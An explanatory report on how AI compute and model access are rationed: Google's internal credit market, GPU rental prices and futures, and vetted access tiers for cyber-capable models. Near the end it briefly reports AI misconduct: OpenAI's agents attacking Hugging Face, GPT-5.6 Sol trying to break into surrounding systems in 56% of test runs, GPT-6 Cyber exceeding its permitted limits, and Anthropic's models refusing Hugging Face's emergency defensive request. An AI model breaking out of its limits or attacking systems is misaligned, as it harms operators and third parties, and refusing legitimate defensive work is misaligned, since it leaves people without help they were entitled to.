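In the worst case, total value could be very low when there were many users. Feldman and colleagues proved a lower bound that falls in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of users. But in their simulations, total value was at least 90% of the maximum, whatever the number of users. Users also had little reason to envy each other, since none valued another's share more than about 3% above their own.

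These simulations suggest that large bidders usually do limited damage. But the worst-case results assume equal budgets, and budgets at an AI company are likely to be very unequal.

Pareto efficiency also takes the distribution of credits as given. A market can be Pareto efficient even if a team with an excellent idea gets almost no chips because it has few credits.

### What the fairness theorem assumes

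Sivan and colleagues measure fairness by the number of chips a team gets over the whole period. A team's fair share is proportional to its budget. They prove that if no team's average price is more than *f* times the overall average, every team gets at least 1/*f* of its fair share.

If the overall average price is 1 credit per chip-hour, a team with 1,000 credits is entitled to 1,000 chip-hours. If it pays 25% more than average, it can buy 800, or 80% of its fair share.

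The value of the guarantee therefore depends on the prices teams happen to pay. Sivan and colleagues observed that teams' average prices varied much less over the long run than prices did from day to day, but published no figures for this. They saw no reason why one team's demand should coincide with high prices.

There are probably exceptions. The paper names conference deadlines as a cause of bursts in demand, and these deadlines affect many research teams in the same week, so those teams will pay more than average. A team that can run its jobs at any time will buy when chips are cheap and get more than its fair share. This rewards flexibility, which is useful to the company, but it also penalizes research teams for conference dates they cannot choose.

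### Ways to game the market

Business units can exploit control over their own currencies by issuing fewer credits after their teams have built up savings. Suppose a business unit has a market weight of 100 and issues 100 credits an hour, so each credit is worth 1 standard unit. Its teams save all their credits for ten hours and hold 1,000. The business unit then cuts its issue to 10 credits an hour, so each new credit is worth 10 standard units. If the old credits have the same value as the new ones, the teams' savings have grown from 1,000 standard units to 10,000.

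Google could fix this by giving each credit a permanent value based on its date of issue, but teams would then hold many kinds of credit with different values. It could instead shrink teams' balances whenever the value of a credit rose, but many teams would complain about losing credits because of a decision by the head of their unit. Sivan and colleagues have not found a solution that is both simple and secure.

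A team can also raise prices for other teams without spending its own credits. Its bid affects the price while the job waits, but the team pays only if the job runs. It could submit a job that needs every chip of one type in one location, which is unlikely ever to start, and program it to stop immediately if it does. Until then, the bid would push up the price and drain the other teams' credits.

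Charging teams for the chips they win, whether or not they use them, would stop this trick. But it would penalise honest teams that win chips and then cannot use them because of a local shortage. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments would charge each job only for the work it displaced, so an impossible job would have no effect on others' payments. However, two jobs using the same chips at the same time could be charged different prices, which users would find hard to understand.

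Google relies partly on its own rules, which forbid teams from intentionally disrupting others. Sivan and colleagues don't report how often anyone has tried these tricks. However, *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems* found that users behaved strategically in Mirage, a working market for time on a sensor network.

Saving credits can cause problems even without bad intent, because prices will jump if many teams spend their savings before the same deadline. Google reduces this risk by capping bids at a multiple of a team's income. But the cap also limits how far a small team can save up for one large experiment, and the ability to save is one of the main advantages of credits over fixed quotas.

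### Markets with several levels and interchangeable chips

Google's original software had no proven method for handling chips that can substitute for one another. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) provides one for an organisation with any number of levels. The company, a business unit or a team can own chips, and teams below the owner in the hierarchy can use them.

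Each business unit spends all the credits it collects from its teams in the company-wide market, so it keeps no profit. Suppose the company has 10 chips that anyone can use, and one unit has 6 of its own. Two teams in the unit have 2 credits and 1 credit, and a team outside it has 2. The unit spends its teams' 3 credits in the company-wide market, where 5 credits are spent on 10 chips, so each chip's price is 0.5 credits. The unit gets 6 chips, adds its own 6 and charges its teams 0.25 credits per chip. Its team with 2 credits gets 8 chips, while the outside team gets 4 for the same number of credits.

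The method also handles jobs that can run in more than one place. Suppose there are 10 chips in Europe and 10 in America. Some teams bid a total of 10 credits for European chips, others bid a total of 30 for American chips, and a flexible team bids 10 for either. Without the flexible team, a chip would cost 1 credit in Europe and 3 in America. The flexible team buys in Europe, which raises the price there to 2. It gets 5 European chips, the teams that need Europe get the other 5, and American chips still cost 3.

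In general, flexible jobs use only the cheapest locations, and a job tied to one location never costs less than a flexible one. This gives teams a reason to make their jobs easier to move. It could also reduce the location conflicts in Google's market, though local prices may be unstable where there are few chips.

Calculating all the prices together is difficult because a team does not always spend its whole bid. Deng and colleagues start by assuming that it does, then correct the error in small steps. In the example with 100 chips and bids of 60, 30 and 30 credits, the starting price is 1.2. The audio team wants only 20 chips, so it would spend 24 credits instead of 30. Total spending is then 114 credits, and the price falls to 1.14. At that price the audio team would spend 22.8 credits, so the price falls again to 1.128, and it keeps falling towards the correct price of 1.125.

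Deng and colleagues proved that a solution exists under reasonable conditions. More than one set of prices may work, but each team gets the same number of chips under all of them. They tested the method on a snapshot of Google's market covering four generations of chips. The errors shrank towards zero over 200 rounds of correction.

The test shows that the software can find the prices for a real company, but not that the resulting allocation is better than the one Google had before. It covers only a single moment, so it leaves out how teams save credits or react when prices change. Each team's credits are also divided in advance among the types of chip it wants.

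### Who receives the credits

Managers still make the most important decision, setting each business unit's weight and each team's income. Deng and colleagues describe this as a top-down planning process outside the market.

Allocating credits is easier than dividing the chips directly. Managers set one number per team instead of a quota for each type of chip in each data centre. They can also let each team decide when and where to run its jobs, and compare what teams achieved per credit even if one used old chips and another used new ones.

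But managers can learn little from the market about which team deserves more credits. Suppose two teams have equal credit incomes, but one has projects worth $1 million to the company and the other's are worth $100,000. Both teams can spend their credits only on chips, so both will eventually spend them all, and at the same prices they will get the same number of chips. Prices help each team choose among its own jobs, but they do not show that one team's work is worth ten times as much as the other's.

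Shneidman and colleagues warned that a market makes an organisation state whose work it wants to favour. Sivan and colleagues reply that everyone at Google wants to maximise the company's value, and that managers can settle disagreements through the usual hierarchy. They are too optimistic, because the researchers who left Google over compute disagreed with its managers about how much long-term research was worth. If the same managers set the credit incomes, those researchers would probably still be short of chips.

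A small income would at least give such researchers more freedom than a small quota. They could save credits for a few weeks, buy chips when prices were low and run an unpopular experiment without asking permission. But they would still have to persuade a manager if they needed a large share of the fleet. Teams can also lobby for credits, just as they can for weights under a fair-share rule.

Managers can also change the prices. Sivan and colleagues suggest discounts for data centres with lower carbon emissions, or for jobs that use the hardware well and save their progress in case of a crash. Someone then has to set the size of each discount, because supply and demand inside the company cannot determine what a tonne of carbon is worth.

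## The open market for compute

Companies in the open market pay for compute with money, so a start-up that rents a cluster has less left for salaries. A team in Google's internal market, by contrast, can spend its credits only on chips. No central authority sets companies' budgets in the open market. How much compute a company can afford depends on its revenue and on how much investors and lenders will advance it.

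### Ways to buy and rent

Companies that want to own accelerators have to order them early. According to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*, the software company Cast AI found that the largest buyers order GPUs up to three years ahead and sell the capacity before the data centre exists. Owners can use their chips as they like, but they lose money if newer chips make theirs obsolete sooner than expected.

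Other companies rent from hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, or from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which buy chips mainly to lease them out. *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how this market works. Its publisher, SemiAnalysis, is a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it sees deals that never become public.

AI developers sign the longest leases, usually for five years, and often for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt cluster holds about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The lease guarantees the neocloud an income, so banks will lend it the money to buy the chips. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and passes the capacity on to a developer. Lenders trust the hyperscaler to pay, and it keeps part of the revenue in return.

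Smaller AI companies mostly rent chips for one to three years. Customers who need them for less time can rent on demand at an hourly price, which the provider rarely changes but cuts when too many chips are idle and raises when all are in use. Between changes, chips go to whoever asks first. "Spot" capacity, which the provider can interrupt, is usually cheaper, but in early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a spot B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Traders also use "spot price" for any short-term rental price.

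Brokers connect buyers with capacity that is hard to find. San Francisco Compute inspects data centres and rents their chips to other companies. One data centre it found was in what looked like a converted chicken coop, according to the October report in Hindustan Times. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*, Nvidia used to rent chips back from neoclouds and sublet them, but has since turned to Lepton, a marketplace that sends customers' jobs to other companies' data centres. Some tenants also divide their clusters and sublet the parts.

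### Prices through 2026

Rents for compute rose after October 2025, when Cast AI expected them to fall sharply within a few quarters. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use far more compute than chatbots. Memory chips also became so expensive that some operators postponed new clusters.

SemiAnalysis tracks H100 rents on one-year contracts, and the New York data company Ornn tracks short-term rents. The table combines their figures with Ornn data from the April report in Hindustan Times and from finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026).

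| Date | Chip and contract | Dollars per GPU-hour | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one year | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| February 2026 | Blackwell, short-term | 2.75 | Ornn |
| March 2026 | H100, one year | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | Blackwell, short-term | 4.08 | Ornn |
| 30 May 2026 | B200, short-term | 6.11 | Ornn |
| 21 June 2026 | B200, short-term | 4.22 | Ornn |

Short-term rents rose by 48% in two months of spring and by another half by the end of May, then fell by 31% in three weeks. They recovered over the summer. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported, using Ornn's data, that B200 rents had more than doubled between January and October. Rents on longer contracts rose more slowly. SemiAnalysis' figure for one-year H100 contracts rose 60% in the year to October.

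Ornn's B200 rental price then fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November before recovering slightly, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the fall from recent peaks at 24% for the newer B300 and 16% for the older H200. Parekh also notes that B200 rents had risen 48% since late August, so the November fall reversed only part of the autumn's increase.

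There is less evidence on longer leases. An unnamed executive told The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the start-up Featherless AI, said he had just agreed to three- to five-year leases on Blackwell chips for up to 20% less than the October average.

SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, did not dispute this but replied that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large connected ones, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*. Musk has a reason to play down the fall because he has chips to rent out, but large connected clusters are harder to replace.

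Some developers were also trying to get rid of capacity. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, in The Information, reports brokers' accounts of AI start-ups that seemed to have rented too much. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. People with spare capacity had more reason to attend, so these percentages don't measure the whole market.

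H100 rents rose over the year while the price of AI models' output fell, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026). This squeezes developers only if their chips don't become more productive. A developer that halves its price per token but gets twice as many tokens from each chip-hour earns as much per chip-hour as before.

### Rationing by contract terms

During the shortage, providers used more than price to choose customers. Towards the end of 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and started asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. Cloud companies often asked for as much as 30% of the cost upfront, and some required start-ups to find a guarantor. SemiAnalysis lists one type of rental as "Sold Out" in February and March 2026, with no price.

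These terms shut out buyers who could have afforded the hourly rent. In 2025, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator wanted 120 GPUs for a two-month training run but could not find a suitable contract. At the March 2026 rate of $2.35 an hour, the run would cost about $410,000. A three-year contract for the same chips at the same rate would cost $7.4 million, and a 30% upfront payment would come to $2.2 million, more than five times the cost of the two-month run.

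Providers have good reasons for such terms. They buy chips with borrowed money, and a customer might leave after two months, just as rents fall. But the terms favour companies with rich investors over those with the most valuable use for the next hour of chip time. Some investors have responded by reserving clusters and renting them to the start-ups they fund. Y Combinator launched its own cluster in July 2026. Such clusters help start-ups that already have a backer, and they make the investor another gatekeeper.

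### Rivals as suppliers

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs that SpaceX had built to train its own Grok models. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that its mixture of chips was a key reason to rent it out. When a training run combines old and new chips, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. SpaceX had also tried to link Colossus 1 to sites more than ten miles away, and the delay between them slowed training further.

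The Information estimated that the Colossus chips were achieving about 11% of their theoretical computing power, compared with 40% at rival developers, according to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*. If the estimate holds for all of Colossus 1, its 220,000 GPUs did only as much work as about 60,000 would at a rival. The lease moved the chips to work that suited them better, because Anthropic wanted them mainly to answer customers' requests, which a few chips can handle without waiting for the rest.

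Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX ran to May 2029 and was worth nearly $45 billion, but either company could end it with 90 days' notice, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Musk said SpaceX had insisted on a short commitment so that it could reassign the chips if demand for AI compute rose sharply, Инк reported.

The flexibility soon became a risk for SpaceX as well. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, SpaceX and Anthropic expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments due to reach $3.1 billion a month. But from early 2027 Anthropic can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about three months' rent at a time, or $9.3 billion at that rate. Nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from Anthropic.

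In November, Anthropic's executives told financial analysts that the deal would not run beyond the second quarter of 2027, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. But Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very likely stay and wanted much more capacity. Both companies may have been bargaining in public. Neither answered Benzinga's questions about the H200 lease.

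Meta's reported decision not to supply Anthropic shows how a trade between rivals can fail. Suppose an hour on a chip is worth $3 to Meta and $5 to Anthropic. If the two companies did not compete, any rent between those amounts would benefit both. But if Meta also expects to lose $3 in profit because Anthropic's products improve, it will ask for at least $6, and Anthropic will refuse. Meta then keeps a chip that is worth more to Anthropic, and customers may miss out on a better product. SpaceX had less to lose, since downloads of the Grok app had fallen by almost 60% between January and April. Meta has not explained its decision, and it may simply have needed the chips.

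### Measuring the price

Most rental contracts are private, so two companies can pay very different prices for the same chips without knowing it. Several firms now publish price indices, but each measures something different. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about one-year contracts. It argues that posted prices are a poor guide because providers often change them only after private contract prices have moved. Silicon Data, a GPU-pricing firm, compiles a daily index from cloud companies, data-centre operators and private rentals, according to 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026).

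Estimates of rental prices can differ widely. Silicon Data put the rent of a B200 at just under $5 in January 2026, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), while Ornn put Blackwell chips at $2.75 in February. B200 rents fell about 23% from their January level early in the year, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), but a fall of that size would explain only about half the gap.

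An index can also move when no provider has changed its price. Suppose one provider charges $2 and another charges $4, so the average is $3. If the cheaper one sells out and its offer disappears from the data, the average jumps to $4. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index designed to resist such jumps.

### Futures and auctions

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date, which lets companies protect themselves against changes in rent. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) has designed two, one for a month's rent of an H100 chip and one for a month's rent of a B200. When a contract ends, one side would pay the other the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index, and the buyer would not receive a chip.

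Suppose a start-up rents 100 H100s by the month and buys 100 contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index rises to $3.00, the contracts pay it 50 cents per chip for each of the month's 730 hours, or $36,500 in total. This covers the increase in its own rent if that has risen by the same amount. If the index falls to $2.00, the start-up pays out $36,500 but saves that much in rent. A neocloud would take the opposite side to protect its income against a fall in rental prices.

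The protection is weaker when the start-up's rent does not follow the index. If its provider raises the rent to $3.40, the extra cost is $65,700 and the contracts cover only $36,500 of it. If the provider has sold out, the contracts do not secure any chips for the start-up, because they pay only in cash.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, has to consider whether compute is uniform enough for such contracts. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that prices vary with the provider, region and contract structure. In mid-June, for example, two online price trackers found B200s for $2.12 to $3.93 an hour, while Ornn's price on 21 June was $4.22. Network connections matter too, as Musk's distinction between large and small clusters suggests. A contract that specified all these details would fit a company's needs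 better, but few others would want to trade it.

The regulator also worries about manipulation. If a company held contracts on 10,000 chips and could push the index up by 10 cents with a few expensive rentals, it would gain $730,000. Manipulation is easier in a market with few large sellers and little public information about deals.

Exchanges were still preparing their contracts at the end of October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). CME Group had planned to start on 5 October but did not get approval in time (The Information, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). Intercontinental Exchange and Architect are developing rival contracts that use other price indices (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). Kalshi, an exchange best known for bets on events, already offered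 a similar product in August. CME Group's chief executive cited Kalshi's product when he objected to the long review of CME's contracts (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

Auctions could allocate the chips themselves. Paul Milgrom designed auctions for radio spectrum, and his company Auctionomics and the exchange builder OneChronos have proposed a combinatorial auction for compute, in which buyers bid on whole packages. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, describes a buyer who would prefer B200s but would accept more hours on H100s at a slightly lower price.

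Package bids matter most for jobs that need several resources together. Suppose a provider auctions 1,000 chips for Monday and Tuesday. A company with a two-day training run would pay $100,000 for both days and nothing for one. Another buyer offers $60,000 for Monday, and a third offers $30,000 for Tuesday. A combinatorial auction would give the training company both days, because its bid exceeds the other two combined. In separate auctions, it might pay just over $60,000 for Monday and then face a new bid of $50,000 for Tuesday. It would have to pay more than $100,000 in total or waste the day it had already bought.

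Salmon expects such a market to attract investment, because companies that can easily resell chip time take less risk when they buy it. In September 2025 the two companies hinted that a launch was near. But a marketplace needs large sellers to take part, and a cloud company that profits from private negotiation has little reason to publish its prices.

### How high rents bring chips into use

The case for the open market is that high prices encourage owners to find idle chips and investors to build more capacity. SpaceX's decision to lease out Colossus 1 is the clearest example, although weak demand for Grok also made that capacity easier to give up. High rents also give owners a reason to keep old chips running. The A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January.

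Falling prices also help keep chips in use. SpaceX has offered the H200s that Anthropic is giving up for about $5 per chip per hour, below the market price of $6.53. If it held out for the market price and the 50,000 chips sat idle for a month, it would lose about $180 million in rent at the lower rate. A manager at Google with a static pool of chips faced no such loss when they sat idle.

Shipments of new chips are growing too. In June, JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. Because companies order chips far ahead, they ordered many of those shipping in 2026 before rents rose. This year's prices will mainly affect later shipments.

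### Where the market fails

The long delay in adding chips also makes shortages worse, because extra demand can only push up the rent until some buyers give up. In April, J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, said that buyers had already claimed all the electrical power available through 2026. Providers have to order chips without knowing what demand will be when the chips arrive. If many providers order during the same shortage, the chips may arrive together and create a glut.

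Buyers make this harder by booking more than they need. Some companies signed oversized contracts because they feared they would not find chips later, and tenants held on to on-demand capacity even as its price rose. Google's teams similarly hoarded quotas, but a company in the open market has to pay for its extra capacity, which eventually pushes it to resell, as some start-ups were doing in November. Until then, the extra bookings make the shortage look worse than it is and encourage other companies to book early too.

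Concentrated supply can also keep rents too high. Suppose a dominant cloud company could rent out 100 chips at $2 an hour or 80 chips at $3. It would earn $240 an hour by leaving 20 idle, compared with $200 if it rented them all. There is no good evidence that cloud companies have held chips back, and in early 2026 they had few to spare. There is better evidence of pricing power among the makers of AI servers, who raised prices by significantly more than their costs rose, according to SemiAnalysis. The CFTC warns that dominant companies in the compute market may also give some customers preferential prices.

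Even a competitive market would underserve buyers whose work benefits the public but earns little. A university team testing models for dangerous behaviour may be unable to pay a deposit or find a guarantor, even if its findings would help every developer. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get access. Futures might make the team's costs more predictable but, unlike subsidised compute, would not help the team pay them.

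Finally, the rent for compute leaves out some costs to people who live near data centres or share a power grid with them. Anthropic has promised to cover any increase in electricity prices that its data centres cause for American consumers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. But the promise is voluntary, other companies share the same power grids, and someone still has to work out how much of a higher electricity bill is due to Anthropic.

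## Access to models by price, usage limits and vetting

Once developers have secured compute, they must decide who may use their models and how much. When compute is short, they limit each customer's use through prices, caps and queues. They restrict dangerous capabilities to applicants who pass vetting.

### Paying by the token or by the month

Businesses and software developers usually pay by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model generates). A job that reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 20,000 would cost $2.40. A fast mode would double that to $4.80.

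Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so another request costs them nothing. Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month, and each task uses 20 cents' worth of chip time. Nine of them run 50 tasks a month, which costs the provider $10 each. The tenth leaves a coding agent running and completes 1,000 tasks, which costs $200. The provider takes in $200 and spends $290. It could raise the fee to $29, but some light users might then cancel, which would force the fee up again. The heavy user also has no reason to skip a task worth only a cent to them, even though it costs the provider 20 cents.

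Charging 20 cents per task would solve both problems. The heavy user would run only tasks worth at least that much, and light users would no longer subsidise anyone. But bills would be hard to predict, since an agent may take ten steps or a thousand. People might also stop trying things whose value they don't know yet.

A cap of 150 tasks a month keeps the fee predictable and cuts the provider's cost to $120, but it blocks the 151st task even if it is worth $5. A provider can avoid this by charging the metered price for tasks beyond the cap.

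AI agents made heavy use much more common, and several providers of coding tools changed their terms in spring 2026. The table draws on The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* and the April report in Hindustan Times.

| Company | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | March | Daily and weekly quotas instead of credits, with extra capacity at per-token prices |
| Anthropic | Late March | Tighter limits at peak hours on weekdays, and for a time double usage outside them |
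| OpenAI | Early April | Billing by the token for companies that use Codex, and a $100 plan for long coding sessions |
| GitHub | 10 April | New limits on Copilot, after which users wait or switch to another model |

OpenAI previously charged companies a flat price per message, so a quick question cost as much as an instruction that took an agent an hour to carry out. It also adjusted its cheaper Plus plan to favour many short sessions across the week over a single intensive one.

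Peak-hour limits, unlike a monthly cap, restrict use only when chips are likely to be busy. Anthropic's limits applied from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, which is morning in America and afternoon in Europe, when many people cannot put off their work. The limits applied equally to urgent and trivial requests, and one user complained of reaching the limit in about 45 minutes. Higher peak prices would have let users with urgent work pay to continue, but raising prices is risky for companies competing hard for users.

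If prices and caps do not reduce demand enough, the service can fail. Anthropic's interface for software developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means nearly 23 hours of downtime. At the 99.99% typical of established cloud companies, downtime would have been 13 minutes. Outages are a bad way to ration compute because they stop valuable and worthless requests alike. They also drive away customers who need reliability. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but switched his company's agent to OpenAI's model because of the outages.

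### Why price does not reveal intent

A security engineer and a criminal may make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or to an attack. An AI developer that judges only the request has to serve both people or refuse both, so it also needs to know who is asking.

Suppose an honest applicant would use a restricted capability to produce a benefit *B*, and a malicious one would use it to cause harm *H*. If *q* is the probability that an applicant is malicious, granting access does more good than harm on average when

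(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *H*.

If *B* is $100,000 and *H* is $100 million, the developer should admit an applicant only if *q* is below about one in 1,000. The fee does not appear in the formula because it only moves money from the applicant to the developer.

Dishonest users could easily outbid honest ones for access to a model, so a high bid would not be reliable evidence of honesty. A hospital might pay $20,000 to find the flaws in its own network, while a gang expecting a $1 million ransom could pay far more. Volunteers who maintain free software might be unable to pay anything.

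Developing attacks with AI is also too cheap for price to keep criminals out. OpenAI's researchers used its GPT-6 Cyber model to help develop exploits (working methods of attack) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that the effort cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

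### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations that could use it to secure important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, so price was not meant to decide who took part.

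By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

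This criterion directs access to where the benefit *B* is largest, but it also favours big companies. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. A town hospital with its own software would probably not qualify.

Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber capabilities eventually, far more than it could select one by one. It has since widened access. It sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 more broadly as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Large customers can also have Mythos scan their code through Claude Security, a product that suggests patches for people to review, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes.

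Security teams that need fewer restrictions can apply to a scheme that Anthropic divided into three tiers in October. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
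| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants must provide more evidence for riskier access. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it carries out background checks, among other controls. It also needs evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or, for a company's own team, proof of its security programme. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

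By November, Mythos 5.2 cost about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview had in April, but customers still had to pass vetting. The government can also overrule Anthropic's choices. It suspended access to Mythos 5 under export controls, and Anthropic later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval.

### OpenAI's tiers and Astra

OpenAI began vetting users for cybersecurity work in February 2026. In April it expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red also gives access to models trained for cybersecurity.

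In OpenAI's own test with advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

OpenAI applied stricter limits to Astra, its next general model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of "alpha testers" got access to its advanced cyber capabilities first. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and companies already in the vetting programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

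OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but the expansion has been narrower than that suggested. According to an OpenAI help page, Astra's standard safeguards still apply to Blue users unless their organisation also has approval for Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so an independent researcher normally cannot get a version of Astra with looser safeguards. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, requires a separate approval as well.

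OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It says a purchase alone does not guarantee access. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were among the early users of GPT-6 Cyber. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks also had early access to Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, as launch partners.

### The costs of vetting

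Strict vetting keeps out honest people. A testing firm with no accreditation or similar proof must have been registered as a business for at least a year to get Red Team Access from Anthropic, however skilled its staff are. Refusals can also do harm in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July, the company turned to Anthropic's models for help. The models refused, and Hugging Face said it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead, Forlini reported.

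Attackers can use open models too. Some security researchers have complained that Daybreak Blue's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers whose models have no safeguards, according to TechCrunch's reporting in The Vanguard USA. Anthropic predicted in June that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Restricting Mythos Preview's release therefore gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they fix flaws before attackers get similar tools.

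Adding more defenders may not speed up repairs much. Anthropic says verifying, reporting and patching flaws now take longer than finding them. If another 1,000 organisations send reports to the same few volunteers, the backlog may grow. This is a reason to expand access gradually and to pay for repairs at the same time.

Developers' own interests could make them too lenient or too strict in vetting applicants. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, while the victims of an attack would bear most of the harm, so it may accept applicants it should refuse. Developers also have a reason to be too strict, because they get little of the benefit when a hospital avoids an attack and could suffer a scandal if one approved customer turned out to be a criminal.

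### Access for outside examiners

Safety researchers and government evaluators often need deeper access to a model than customers get, because safeguards can hide what it is able or inclined to do. In one OpenAI test with very hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI switched off its cyber safeguards for the test, so an outsider with an ordinary account could not repeat it.

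Most of the figures come from the developers, so independent checks are needed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. International Business Times noted that independent verification of the model's results was still limited.

Free credits solve only the problem of price and do not switch off any safeguards. In February, OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws. It is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Both are for people who defend software, not for those who test whether a model is safe.

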